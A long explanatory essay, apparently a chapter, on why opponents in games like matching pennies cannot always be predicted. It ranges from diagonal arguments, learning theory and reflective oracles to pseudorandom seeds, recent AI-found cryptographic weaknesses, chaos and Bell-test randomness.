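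Brand and Dowe also consider programs that may run for ever without answering, and they count running for ever as choosing one of the two sides. The guesser then has a winning strategy. To avoid losing, its opponent would sometimes have to detect that the guesser's program will run for ever and show the other side, but no program can reliably detect this.

### A race for computing time

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) applies a similar argument to people. He imagines an "avoider" whose overriding aim is to prove a predictor wrong. The avoider knows everything the predictor knows, reasons reliably and has enough time to finish reasoning before choosing.

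If the avoider chose at random among n options, the predictor would succeed one time in n, so the avoider could lower the predictor's success rate by adding options. In Scriven's Cold War example, a defender who can protect only one city has a 75% chance of stopping an attack on that city. If the attacker chooses at random between two cities, the defender stops 37.5% of attacks. With five cities, the defender stops only 15%. Scriven thinks the avoider can do better by repeating the predictor's calculation and then doing something other than what it predicts. If so, no true information available to both can imply a correct prediction.

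If there are only two options, a bystander can still predict the avoider by reversing the predictor's answer, unless the avoider also knows what the bystander knows and wants to prove the bystander wrong instead. An avoider who has n options and knows all the predictions can always prove n − 1 predictors wrong, because at least one option will not have been predicted. Predicting percentages doesn't help either. If a predictor expects the avoider to choose from the first half of the options 70% of the time, the avoider can do so 30% of the time.

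In 1966 Lewis and Richardson replied, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, that Scriven had relied on a hidden premise that his predictor and avoider can both have enough computing time. The predictor needs enough time to finish the prediction, or its failure is uninteresting, and the avoider needs enough to repeat the predictor's calculation. But the predictor has to allow for what the avoider will do, including that repetition, so each may need more time than the other.

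For example, suppose that each needs to do at least one more step than the other in order to finish. If the predictor can do x steps and the avoider y, both will finish only if

x ≥ y + 1 and y ≥ x + 1,

which is impossible. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction is right. If only the avoider finishes, the predictor has to guess.

Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be an avoider it can't predict, but they deny Scriven's claim that there could be an avoider no predictor can predict. Giving the avoider unlimited time wouldn't make Scriven's argument work, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then neither would ever finish. Brand and Dowe point out that this reply relies on Turing's result about programs that may never stop, though Lewis and Richardson don't mention it.

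Program D shows that Lewis and Richardson are right about this. D defeats F, but any predictor with enough time to run D can predict it. But Lewis and Richardson agree with Scriven that every predictor has a possible avoider, so no agent can foresee every opponent. A predictor with more computing time than its opponents may still beat many of them.

Some predictions can come true even if everyone knows about them. Scriven discusses Herbert Simon's result about election forecasts. Suppose that 52% of voters would support a candidate if the published forecast were 50%, and that support falls by 0.2 points for every point the forecast rises. A forecast of 51.7% will then come true. Scriven's counterexample is an electorate in which some voters switch sides as soon as the forecast shows their candidate winning. If the candidate would get 52% when forecast to lose but only 47% when forecast to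 win, neither forecast can be right. The pollster is in the same position as F, because the voters' reaction jumps from one side of 50% to the other.

### Predictors inside the universe

Unlimited computing time would not let an agent predict every opponent. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, analyses any physical device that observes, remembers or predicts. In his example of prediction, a scientist programs a computer to simulate part of the universe, then uses the result to answer yes-or-no questions. The scientist and the computer are themselves part of that universe.

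This makes it possible to ask a device a question it can't answer correctly, such as whether its answer to this very question will be no. Similarly, two devices can be asked questions that they can't both answer correctly. Suppose device A has to say whether B will answer yes, while B has to say whether A will answer no. If A is right, their answers are the same, and if B is right, their answers are different. This is the game of matching pennies, in which A wins if the answers match. The argument assumes that both questions can be asked at the same time.

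Wolpert's results don't depend on the laws of physics, and they would hold even for a device that could do things no computer can. He concludes that Laplace was wrong, in this limited sense, to think that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future without error. His conclusion applies even to a universe without chaos or quantum randomness.

Wolpert's later paper *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) includes a proof that no two devices can "strongly infer" each other. Roughly, one device strongly infers another if it can work out how the other would answer any question. A universe can contain at most one device that can strongly infer all the others. One-way prediction is still possible, so Poincaré's all-knowing mind might win every game of chance against people. But if two such minds shared a universe, they couldn't both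 count on winning.

### Learning from experience

An agent that can't read its opponent's code or mind can still learn from how the opponent has played. But Foster and Young (2001) show in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* that it can be impossible for two rational players to learn to predict even the probabilities of each other's moves, however often they meet.

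In one example, players A and B show coins once a day, and the loser buys the winner a snack. If the coins match, A wins an ice cream for two heads or a milkshake for two tails. If they differ, B wins a coke when A showed heads or a bag of chips when A showed tails. Neither player knows how much the other likes each snack.

Suppose B has been alternating for ten days and is due to show tails. A expects tails, so A plans to show tails too. But if B also predicts well, she expects this and shows heads, and A's prediction is wrong. Whenever the players' predictions lead both of them to a definite choice, at least one of those predictions will be wrong. So if both players are predicting well, at least one of them must be mixing.

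A rational player mixes only if both actions are equally good. Let x be how much B gains by showing tails instead of heads when A shows heads, and let y be how much she gains by showing heads instead of tails when A shows tails. If she thinks A will show heads with probability a, she is indifferent only if

ax = (1 − a)y.

Suppose B estimates from the first ten days that a is 0.127. She will mix only if x is exactly 873/127 (about 6.87) times y. If x is even slightly larger, she will show tails for certain.

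B could have seen only a finite number of different ten-day histories, so she could have reached only finitely many estimates. Her tastes, however, could lie anywhere in a continuous range. The probability that they exactly fit one of those estimates is zero. The same is true on every other day, so on any given day at least one player is predicting badly.

This version assumes that the players care only about the current day. Foster and Young prove a similar result for players who plan ahead. It applies to matching pennies and many other zero-sum games when small random amounts are added to the payoffs. Whatever method the players use to learn from each other's moves, at least one of them will almost certainly never learn to predict the other's probabilities. Their strategies won't settle close to an equilibrium either.

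Suppose both players of ordinary matching pennies always choose the best reply to the other's average play so far. In the long run each shows heads half the time, as in equilibrium, so an outside observer might not notice anything wrong. But neither player learns to predict what the other will do next.

The theorem also assumes that players are so strictly rational that they would stop mixing strategies for any gain, however small. The same pair showed in 2003 that players who are only nearly rational, and who test hypotheses about each other, can learn to predict well most of the time.

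### A grain of truth

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Foster and Young's. Their players start with beliefs about the opponent's strategy for the whole repeated game, update these beliefs after each round, and always choose the best reply given what they believe. If each player's beliefs give some weight, however small, to the strategy the opponent is really using, both learn to predict the probabilities of each other's moves and end up playing close to an equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called this weight a grain of truth.

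A guesser can learn to predict an opponent even if it initially gives the opponent's true rule only a small probability. Suppose the opponent follows a definite rule, and the guesser initially gives that rule a 1 in 1,000 chance. The guesser must then give any sequence of moves the rule produces a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. Each time the guesser rates the next move as a toss-up, the probability it gives to the whole sequence halves. Ten toss-ups would reduce it to 1 in 1,024, which is too low, so the guesser can rate a move as a toss-up at most nine times.

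In some games the assumption is easy to satisfy. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose two people play it repeatedly, and each expects the other to cooperate until some unknown date or until somebody betrays, and to betray forever after that. The best reply to these beliefs is another strategy of the same kind, so each player's beliefs can include what the other is actually doing.

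Predicting an opponent is much harder in matching pennies. Foster and Young imagine two players who each believe that the other shows heads with a fixed but unknown probability. Given that belief, each player will almost always choose one side with certainty, heads in some rounds and tails in others, depending on what the other has done so far. Neither player therefore shows heads with a fixed probability, so each player's belief rules out how the other actually plays.

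John Nachbar proved in 1997 that this difficulty is very general. His argument, applied to matching pennies, is roughly this. Suppose the guesser can learn to predict every strategy in some class, and its own best reply is a definite strategy, S, in the same class. If the class is reasonably broad, it also includes a strategy that works out what S would show and shows the other side. The guesser loses every round against this strategy, which contradicts the assumption that it can learn to predict the strategy and so start winning. The contrary strategy defeats a learner in the same way that program D defeats a predictor.

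Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, break the theorem down into four conditions that can't all hold in games like this:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class still contains a strategy after simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- The class always contains a reply that is close to the best.
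- For every randomised strategy, the class contains a definite strategy that only ever does what the randomised one had a reasonable chance of doing.

Anyone who wants rational players to learn to predict each other in matching pennies has to give up one of the other three.

### Why forecasters may need chance

A forecaster who can't learn every pattern might aim for the more modest goal of calibration. Forecasters are calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they give a 70% chance of rain, on about 40% of the days when they give a 40% chance, and so on. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that forecasters who update their beliefs by the rules of probability must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run.

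Three years later, David Oakes proved that no deterministic method of forecasting is calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes. In Dawid's example, it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. It therefore rains on every day with a forecast of 40% and on no day with a forecast of 60%. The forecaster can notice this, but any new deterministic method will fail in the same way if the weather responds to its forecasts.

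Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in a 1998 paper that a forecaster who randomises can get as close to calibration as desired. This holds even against an adversary who controls the weather and knows the forecaster's method, as long as the adversary must choose each day's weather before seeing that day's random draw.

Suppose the forecaster secretly tosses a coin each day to choose between 49% and 51%. The adversary wants rain when the forecast is 49% and sunshine when it is 51%, but doesn't know which forecast is coming. If it rains half the time, both forecasts are off by only one percentage point. If it rains more often, the forecaster can switch to higher numbers.

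Sergiu Hart found a short proof that uses von Neumann's minimax theorem. If the adversary had to announce the probability of rain first, the forecaster could repeat it, rounded to the nearest percentage point. By the theorem, the order of play doesn't matter, so the forecaster must have a mixed strategy that works just as well without the announcement.

Calibration is much easier than prediction, though. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, even though anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict tomorrow's weather. In matching pennies, a guesser who relied on such forecasts would win only half the rounds against an opponent who alternated heads and tails.

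Randomness can also help a program learn patterns. Brand and Dowe describe a collection of patterns that no deterministic program can learn in full, but that a program using random draws can learn with probability 1.

### Oracles that randomise

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An oracle that could tell whether any ordinary program will stop would greatly help predict ordinary programs. But Fallenstein and colleagues point out that it wouldn't let two players who can both consult it predict each other, because it can't answer every question about programs that use it.

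They propose a "reflective oracle", which can. A program gives the oracle a probability p and the code of any program that outputs 0 or 1, and asks whether that program's chance of outputting 1 is greater than p. The oracle always answers yes if the chance is greater and no if it is smaller. If the chance is exactly p, it may answer at random.

A program can query an oracle about whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then do the opposite of the answer. If the chance of a 1 were above one half, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0. If the chance were below one half, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1. The chance must therefore be exactly one half. In that case the oracle can answer by tossing a fair coin, so the program outputs 1 half the time and there is no contradiction. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that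 an oracle can answer all questions of this kind consistently.

Suppose both players of matching pennies use the oracle. The guesser asks which side its opponent is more likely to show, and shows that side. The opponent asks the same question about the guesser and shows the other side. If the guesser were more likely to show heads, the opponent would always show tails, so the guesser would always show tails too, which is a contradiction. The guesser can't be more likely to show tails either, for the same reason. So each player must show heads exactly half the time.

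Players who use a reflective oracle to choose their best replies always play an equilibrium, and for every equilibrium there is an oracle that leads to it. The players treat one another as ordinary parts of the world, as Kadane and Larkey recommended, and still arrive at the equilibrium that Harsanyi expected. But the oracle gives a new random answer each time, so each player can predict only the probability distribution over the other's moves, not which move the other will make.

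No computer could be a reflective oracle, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that a program can approximate one. The program keeps revising its estimates of the oracle's answers, and they eventually settle on the right values, though there is no general way to know how close they are at any point. With a reflective oracle, an agent's beliefs can contain a grain of truth even if its world includes other agents as powerful as itself.

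Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom worked on that paper, have since corrected and extended it. They construct a class of strategies that includes every strategy an ordinary program could follow, and the best replies to beliefs about the class. Rational players whose beliefs cover the class end up playing close to an equilibrium in any repeated game whose payoffs a program can calculate. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up showing each side about half the time.

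The players don't even need to know the rules of the game or that they have opponents. They can pick a hypothesis about the world at random, favoring more likely ones, act on it for a while and then pick again. Players who use this method, called Thompson sampling, also end up close to an equilibrium.

Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule this out, because some of the class's randomised strategies have no definite counterpart, which breaks his last condition. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply either, because it requires payoffs that could take any value in a continuous range, whereas here a program must be able to specify them. The oracle can also answer in ways that make two actions exactly equally good.

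The weakest assumption is that all the players use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues admit this is hard to justify for real players but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to design agents that predict both their own actions and everyone else's. Each agent has beliefs about the whole universe, including itself, and considers simpler universes more likely. Since two similar agents take less code to describe than two different ones, the agent expects others to resemble it to some extent. Its own choices are therefore evidence about theirs, as in evidential decision theory.

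If two copies of such an agent play the prisoner's dilemma, each expects the other to make the same choice, so both cooperate. Under standard game theory, both should betray. In matching pennies, resembling an opponent is less useful for the player who isn't the guesser. If the two copies always showed the same side, the guesser would win every round, and the other copy would need to flip a private coin to prevent this.

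## What greater computing power cannot predict

A player without a coin at the table could toss one in private beforehand, write down the results and show them in order. How safe this is depends on the length of the list and the opponent's memory. Game theorists study this with finite automata, which are players with a fixed number of memory states. Each state determines a move, and the opponent's reply determines the next state. Showing heads every time takes one state, alternating heads and tails takes two, and repeating a list of n tosses forever takes at most n.

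### Larger memories

A player whose automaton has 1,000 states plays endless matching pennies against a much larger guesser. Both may choose their automata at random before the game but can't toss coins during it. The smaller player draws a list of 1,000 tosses beforehand and repeats it throughout the game. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991) proved that as the list gets longer, this strategy becomes almost as safe as tossing a fresh coin every round, unless the guesser's size grows exponentially with the length of the list.

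The guesser's state when the list restarts, together with the tosses, determines everything it does until the list ends. From any one starting state, the guesser is guessing 1,000 coin tosses, so its chance of getting at least 600 right is about 1 in 7 billion. For a guesser with a million states, the chance that any starting state does this well is still below 1 in 7,000. If none does, the guesser can't win 60% of the rounds in the long run. With a list of 2,000 tosses, the chance of getting 60% right from any one starting state falls to about 1 in 6 billion billion, so the guesser would need nearly a billion times as many states to have the same upper limit on its chance of success.

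A large enough guesser can win almost every round. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, describes Ben-Porath's method as guessing and refuting. The guesser works through a list of all the automata with n states, moving to the next after each loss. There are

n^(2n+1) · 2^n

automata on that list, or about 10²⁴ when n is only 10. Makarov found a smaller solution, with roughly 2^n states multiplied by some power of n. A guesser that intends to win every round needs to know only what its opponent does after losing, so it can treat many automata as the same.

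Makarov also showed that a guesser needs nearly 2ⁿ states to match every n-state player. A ten-state player can repeat any of 99 different cycles of ten tosses, not counting those that repeat a shorter cycle. The guesser needs a separate loop of at least ten states to match each one, so it needs at least 990 states, which is close to 2¹⁰ (1,024).

*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) shows that a guesser with 2.001^k states can predict almost every move of a k-state player when k is large. A guesser with 1.999^k states does nearly as well, so accuracy doesn't drop sharply below 2^k states. Neyman and Spencer left open how well a much smaller guesser can do, such as one with 1.5^k states.

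The exponential growth in the number of states exaggerates how much equipment the guesser needs. A computer with 1,000 bits of memory can be in 2^1,000 states, but it can record only about 1,000 tosses. A guesser who has recorded the whole list can predict every move when it repeats, and an ordinary phone can store billions of tosses. A repeating list is therefore safe against a guesser with little memory, or until it starts to repeat.

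A guesser with unlimited memory could also consider every 1,000-state automaton that fits the opponent's moves so far, and predict the move that most of them would make next. As with the list of a million programs, this limits the guesser's mistakes, here to about 21,000 even in an endless game. Neyman conjectured in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that unlimited memory is almost useless against a large automaton if the game is short enough.

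Neyman also considered a player who remembers only the last n rounds. Such a player can keep an unlimited opponent from gaining an advantage for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with n. The player draws a long list of coin tosses in advance and uses the last n moves to find the right place in it. If n is 100, the chance that any run of 100 moves appears twice in a trillion rounds is about 1 in 2.5 million. This reduces the memory the player needs but not the randomness, since the player's rulebook must still contain a trillion tosses.

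### A computing race

Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* compares players by computing time instead of memory. One program, the predictor, tries to match the moves of another, the evader. Hibbard proves that for any computable limit on the evader's computing time, some predictor will eventually foresee every move of every evader within that limit. This predictor runs all possible evaders up to a certain length, discards those that don't fit the moves so far and copies the first one left. Reversing the predictor's answers gives an evader that eventually escapes every predictor within the same limit. So whichever side has a large enough advantage in computing power eventually wins.

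Nobody could ever have the advantage this proof uses. A program of 400 bits is about as long as 50 typed characters, and there are more possible programs of that length than the 10¹²⁰ operations that the physicist Seth Lloyd estimates the universe could have performed in its history.

Hibbard therefore also simulated the race with simple programs, which used tables to learn their opponents' habits. A program's table grew when it won a round and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one side eventually took all the computing resources and kept them. The rules made this likely by giving the winner of one round an advantage in the next. But when Hibbard made random choices more frequent, neither side could keep all the resources.

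Hibbard saw this race as a reason to worry that AI would concentrate power in a small group of people, since markets and wars also reward those who predict their opponents. The simulation supports only part of that worry, because it shows that an advantage in prediction can grow when the winner takes the loser's resources, but also that randomising can stop that growth.

A forum post called *more on predicting agents* suggests measuring the relative intelligence of two opponents by whether one can predict the other without being predictable to it. One commenter objected that nothing would then be smarter than a random number generator, which isn't intelligent at all.

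### How many coin tosses a player needs

Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, consider a player who must play n rounds with only r coin tosses. An opponent with unlimited computing power can list all 2^r possible toss sequences and work out the moves each would produce. In each round, it then predicts the move produced by most of the sequences that fit the player's moves so far.

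If the remaining possibilities are evenly split, the opponent breaks even on average but crosses out half of the list. If they all agree, it learns nothing but is certain to win. Whatever the split, its expected winnings plus the expected number of times the list halves add up to at least 1 a round. Since the list can halve only r times in total, the opponent's average payoff is at least

1 − r/n.

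A player with 900 coin tosses for 1,000 rounds loses at least 0.1 per round on average. Tossing a coin in each of the first 900 rounds and then losing the last 100 gives exactly this average loss, so no other use of the tosses can do better.

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extends the result to every two-player zero-sum game in which the players need to randomise. In any equilibrium of the repeated game, the amount of randomness they use has to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In games where everyone can gain from cooperating, a fixed number of random bits may be enough for any number of rounds, because the players can enforce cooperation by threatening future punishment.

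The opponent in these proofs has to consider up to 2^900 possibilities, which no real computer could do. A few hundred tosses may therefore be enough for a real player, if there is a way to stretch them into a longer sequence.

### Stretching a short seed

A sequence can look random and still be easy to predict. Pavlovic and colleagues give the example of writing 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary, which produces 0110111001011101111000. If the sequence is long enough, 0s and 1s appear about equally often, as do all combinations of any given length. A guesser who recognises the rule wins every round, even though counting frequencies alone would give no advantage.

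A good pseudorandom sequence should be hard to predict even for an opponent who knows the rule that generates it, as long as the starting seed is secret. Cryptographers know how to build one from any one-way function, a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is easy, for example, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.

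Budinich and Fortnow describe a generator based on a one-way function f that never gives the same output for two different inputs. The player picks a secret number x at random as part of the seed and calculates f(x), f(f(x)), and so on, until there is a number for each round. The player uses these numbers in reverse order. Another part of the seed selects some of the binary digits in each number, and the player shows heads if the sum of those digits is even and tails if it is odd. The player already has all the numbers, but to predict the next move, the opponent would in effect have to work out an earlier number from a later one, which means reversing f.

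The guarantee applies to opponents whose computing time grows no faster than some power of n, the number of rounds. For any such opponent and any power c, the chance of guessing the next move is at most

1/2 + 1/n^c

once n is large enough. The guesser's average gain is twice the excess over one half, so it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other power. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a sequence with this property also passes every other feasible test of randomness.

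The seed has to be long enough that the opponent can't try every possibility. A computer that tested 10¹⁸ seeds a second could try all the 64-bit seeds in about 18 seconds, but would need about 11 trillion years for all the 128-bit seeds. Adding 20 bits to the seed would offset a millionfold increase in the computer's speed. A pseudorandom player can therefore be safe from a predictor with vastly more computing power, unlike a program protected by the diagonal argument, which has to be able to outrun its predictor.

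Budinich and Fortnow prove that this protection depends entirely on whether one-way functions exist. If they do, players with limited computing time can come very close to the equilibrium of matching pennies with far fewer than n random bits. If they don't, a feasible program can predict such players better than chance. Hubáček and colleagues prove that, without one-way functions, a program could also profit against such players in every repeated two-player zero-sum game by reconstructing enough of their secret randomness from past moves, though they leave open how large the profit could be.

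Computing power can also make a player harder to predict. Under a further assumption, Budinich and Fortnow show that a player with more computing time than the opponent can stay unpredictable with even fewer random bits. The number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so doubling the length of the game adds a fixed number of bits. A commenter on *more on predicting agents* recommends a similar defence for agents without true randomness. They can use their computing power to generate pseudorandom numbers that others would need a lot of computation to reproduce.

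### Will the codes hold?

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Yam News still listed that question as open in late November 2026. An opponent can check a seed quickly by running the generator and comparing the results with the moves so far. If P equals NP, finding a seed is feasible too, and no pseudorandom sequence is safe in the sense above. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that one-way functions exist, because a problem can be hard in a few cases and easy in most, and almost every seed has to be hard to find.

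In practice, people rely on functions that experts have tried and failed to break. One is AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. A player can encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret AES key and use the digits of the results as coin tosses. An opponent who recovered the key would know every future move.

AI has recently become much better at looking for weaknesses in such functions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One targets a weakened version of AES that scrambles the data seven times instead of the usual ten. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), this attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. But an attacker would still need the encryptions of about 2¹⁰⁵ (roughly 4 × 10³¹) messages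 of their choice. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer Aumasson sees no threat to full AES and thinks the model's failure to find a stronger attack may be more significant than what it found.

The other attack did much more damage. HAWK was a method for signing digital documents, designed to withstand quantum computers, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering it as a standard. Chip.pl's *Eksperci byli w błędzie przez dwa lata* (2026) reports that experts had studied HAWK for more than two years before the model found a hidden symmetry in about 60 hours. This reduced the estimated number of operations needed to break the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The researchers then recovered a key in under four hours on one server.

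HAWK-256 was only a test version, and the larger versions still could not be broken in practice. Aumasson estimates that breaking HAWK-512 now takes at most 2¹⁰⁸ operations, instead of the intended 2¹²⁸. Repairing HAWK would have made it too slow or cumbersome to compete, so its designers withdrew it.

AI has also explained some numbers that only looked arbitrary. TechRadar's *What AI mostly brings is persistence* reports that an internal Claude model took less than half an hour to trace the origins of five seeds that the US National Security Agency had used to generate encryption curves. People had suspected for more than 25 years that the seeds concealed a back door, but the model found no weakness.

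Over the Thanksgiving weekend in November 2026, rumours spread that AI had broken 2048-bit RSA, which protects online banking, but nobody had found a practical way to break RSA. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Anthropic had found a theoretical weakness in a more specialised method, with no practical consequences for today's systems.

A player who uses AES therefore still has good protection, but the evidence for that is years of failed attacks, and HAWK had also survived years of attacks. Physical sources of randomness don't depend on unproved mathematics.

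### Chaos

Chaotic systems are one source of uncertainty that greater computing power cannot remove. In these systems, tiny differences in starting conditions grow exponentially. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos would limit even an agent with unlimited memory and computing power. The agent's measurements would still be approximate, and in a chaotic system approximate measurements allow even rough forecasts only a short time ahead.

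If an error starts at E and doubles every d days, it reaches size L after

d · log₂(L/E) days.

Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, and that the forecast is useless once it is 5 degrees out.

| Error in today's measurement | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.1 degrees | 11 days |
| 0.01 degrees | 18 days |
| 0.001 degrees | 25 days |
| 0.0000001 degrees | 51 days |

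Each additional digit of accuracy in the temperature measurement extends the forecast by 6.6 days. A forecast for a year ahead would require measuring today's temperature to within about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁵ degrees. A faster computer can reduce errors in the calculation, but it can't make the measurements more precise. Heninger and Johnson add that quantum uncertainty makes perfect measurement impossible, and that chaos can amplify atomic-scale uncertainty to a visible scale surprisingly quickly.

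The real atmosphere is more complicated than this example, but Heninger and Johnson wrote in 2023 that detailed simulations became worse than historical averages after about ten days. In many chaotic systems, an agent that can't predict what will happen on a particular day can still predict the distribution. Other chaotic systems change their behaviour unpredictably over time, so even the distribution is hard to forecast.

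Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which could make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people. Individual neurons can behave chaotically, but whether this affects people's decisions is an open question. One commenter replied that people manipulate each other all the time without superhuman foresight. The experiments on matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors also suggest that people can be fairly predictable without anyone measuring their neurons.

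### Steering instead of predicting

Another commenter on the post objects that intelligent agents often don't need to predict chaotic systems. An expert pinball player tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it, and away from the parts of the table where its path is most chaotic, rather than calculating the whole path. Similarly, people respond to unpredictable weather by building roofs.

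Frequent correction can replace long-range prediction. Suppose an agent is guiding an object whose position it can measure to within a millimetre, and errors double every second. If the agent plans ten seconds ahead and makes no corrections, the object could end up about a metre off course. If the agent measures and corrects every second, the error never gets much larger than two millimetres.

Sensitivity to small changes can even help an agent that wants control, because a tiny push at the right moment can have a large effect later. But the agent has to know which push to make, and its influence fades if it can't keep making corrections. Other agents may be making corrections too. As one commenter points out, they can make themselves very hard to steer by basing their decisions on randomness that nobody else can influence.

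An agent can deal with the unpredictability of pinball and bad weather by steering, but a guesser in matching pennies has nothing to steer when its opponent chooses by tossing a coin. Unless it can interfere with the coin or persuade the opponent to stop tossing it, the guesser can only decline to play.

### Quantum randomness

Chaos makes outcomes hard to predict, though they may still have been fixed all along. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for some events, such as whether a photon passes through a half-silvered mirror. In 1964 the physicist John Bell worked out how to test whether each photon carries hidden instructions that a more advanced physicist could read.

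A later version of Bell's test works like a game. Two partners sit in separate rooms, and a referee asks each of them question 0 or question 1, chosen at random. Each replies "heads" or "tails" without knowing what the other was asked. To win, their replies must match, unless both get question 1, in which case their replies must differ.

Suppose the partners fix all their replies in advance and win whenever at least one of them gets question 0. The first partner's reply to question 0 must match both of the second partner's replies, so the second partner gives the same reply to either question. The first partner's reply to question 1 must match that reply too. But then the partners lose when both get question 1, because their replies still match. They can therefore win in at most three of the four cases, or 75% of the time, and choosing among fixed plans at random can't raise the average above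 that.

If the partners instead base their replies on measurements of entangled particles, whose results are correlated as quantum mechanics predicts, they can win about 85% of the time. In 2015 three groups of physicists beat the 75% limit in experiments that ruled out the main alternative explanations simultaneously. They made the two measurements far enough apart that even a signal travelling at the speed of light could not have passed between them in time.

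The win rate also limits how well anyone else could predict the replies. If the partners win with probability w, and S stands for 8w − 4, then according to quantum mechanics nobody can guess one partner's reply to a given question with a probability above

1/2 + (1/2)√(2 − S²/4).

At a win rate of 75%, the maximum chance of predicting a reply correctly is 100%, so the replies could be completely predictable. The maximum falls to about 87% at a win rate of 80%, and to 50%, the same as for a fair coin, at the quantum limit of about 85.4%. This maximum applies even to the manufacturer of the measuring devices, and more computing power doesn't raise it.

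The guarantee holds only if the rooms leak no information to each other or to the opponent, and the referee's questions are independent of any hidden instructions in the particles. If something in the distant past had determined both the questions and the instructions, the partners could win every time with fixed replies. No experiment can completely rule this out, though most physicists find it far-fetched.

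Bell tests also do not prove that the universe is indeterministic. In a version of quantum mechanics that David Bohm published in 1952, particles always have definite positions that determine every result, and distant particles influence each other instantly. But nobody can learn the positions precisely enough to predict the results, so the results would serve a player in matching pennies as well as true chance would.

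In 2025 physicists at NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder launched a public service that produces random numbers from a Bell test. Their photons beat the 75% limit only slightly, so each attempt uses millions of measurements and condenses them into 512 bits. In its first 40 days, the service succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts. It publishes a record that lets outsiders check the processing for tampering. The test itself needs some random numbers to choose the questions. The results are public, so they suit a public lottery but not the choice of a secret move, for which a player would need a private device.

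Another team, led by JPMorganChase and the quantum-computing company Quantinuum, certified randomness over the internet in 2025 without a Bell test. The team used a small random seed to generate problems that a quantum computer can solve quickly but an ordinary computer can't. It sent them to a 56-qubit quantum computer, whose answers are naturally random, and required a quick response. Supercomputers checked a sample of the answers, and the team certified 71,313 bits of randomness. The certificate is valid only if the opponent can't solve the problems quickly on an ordinary computer. An opponent with enough computing power could fake the answers and know them in advance.
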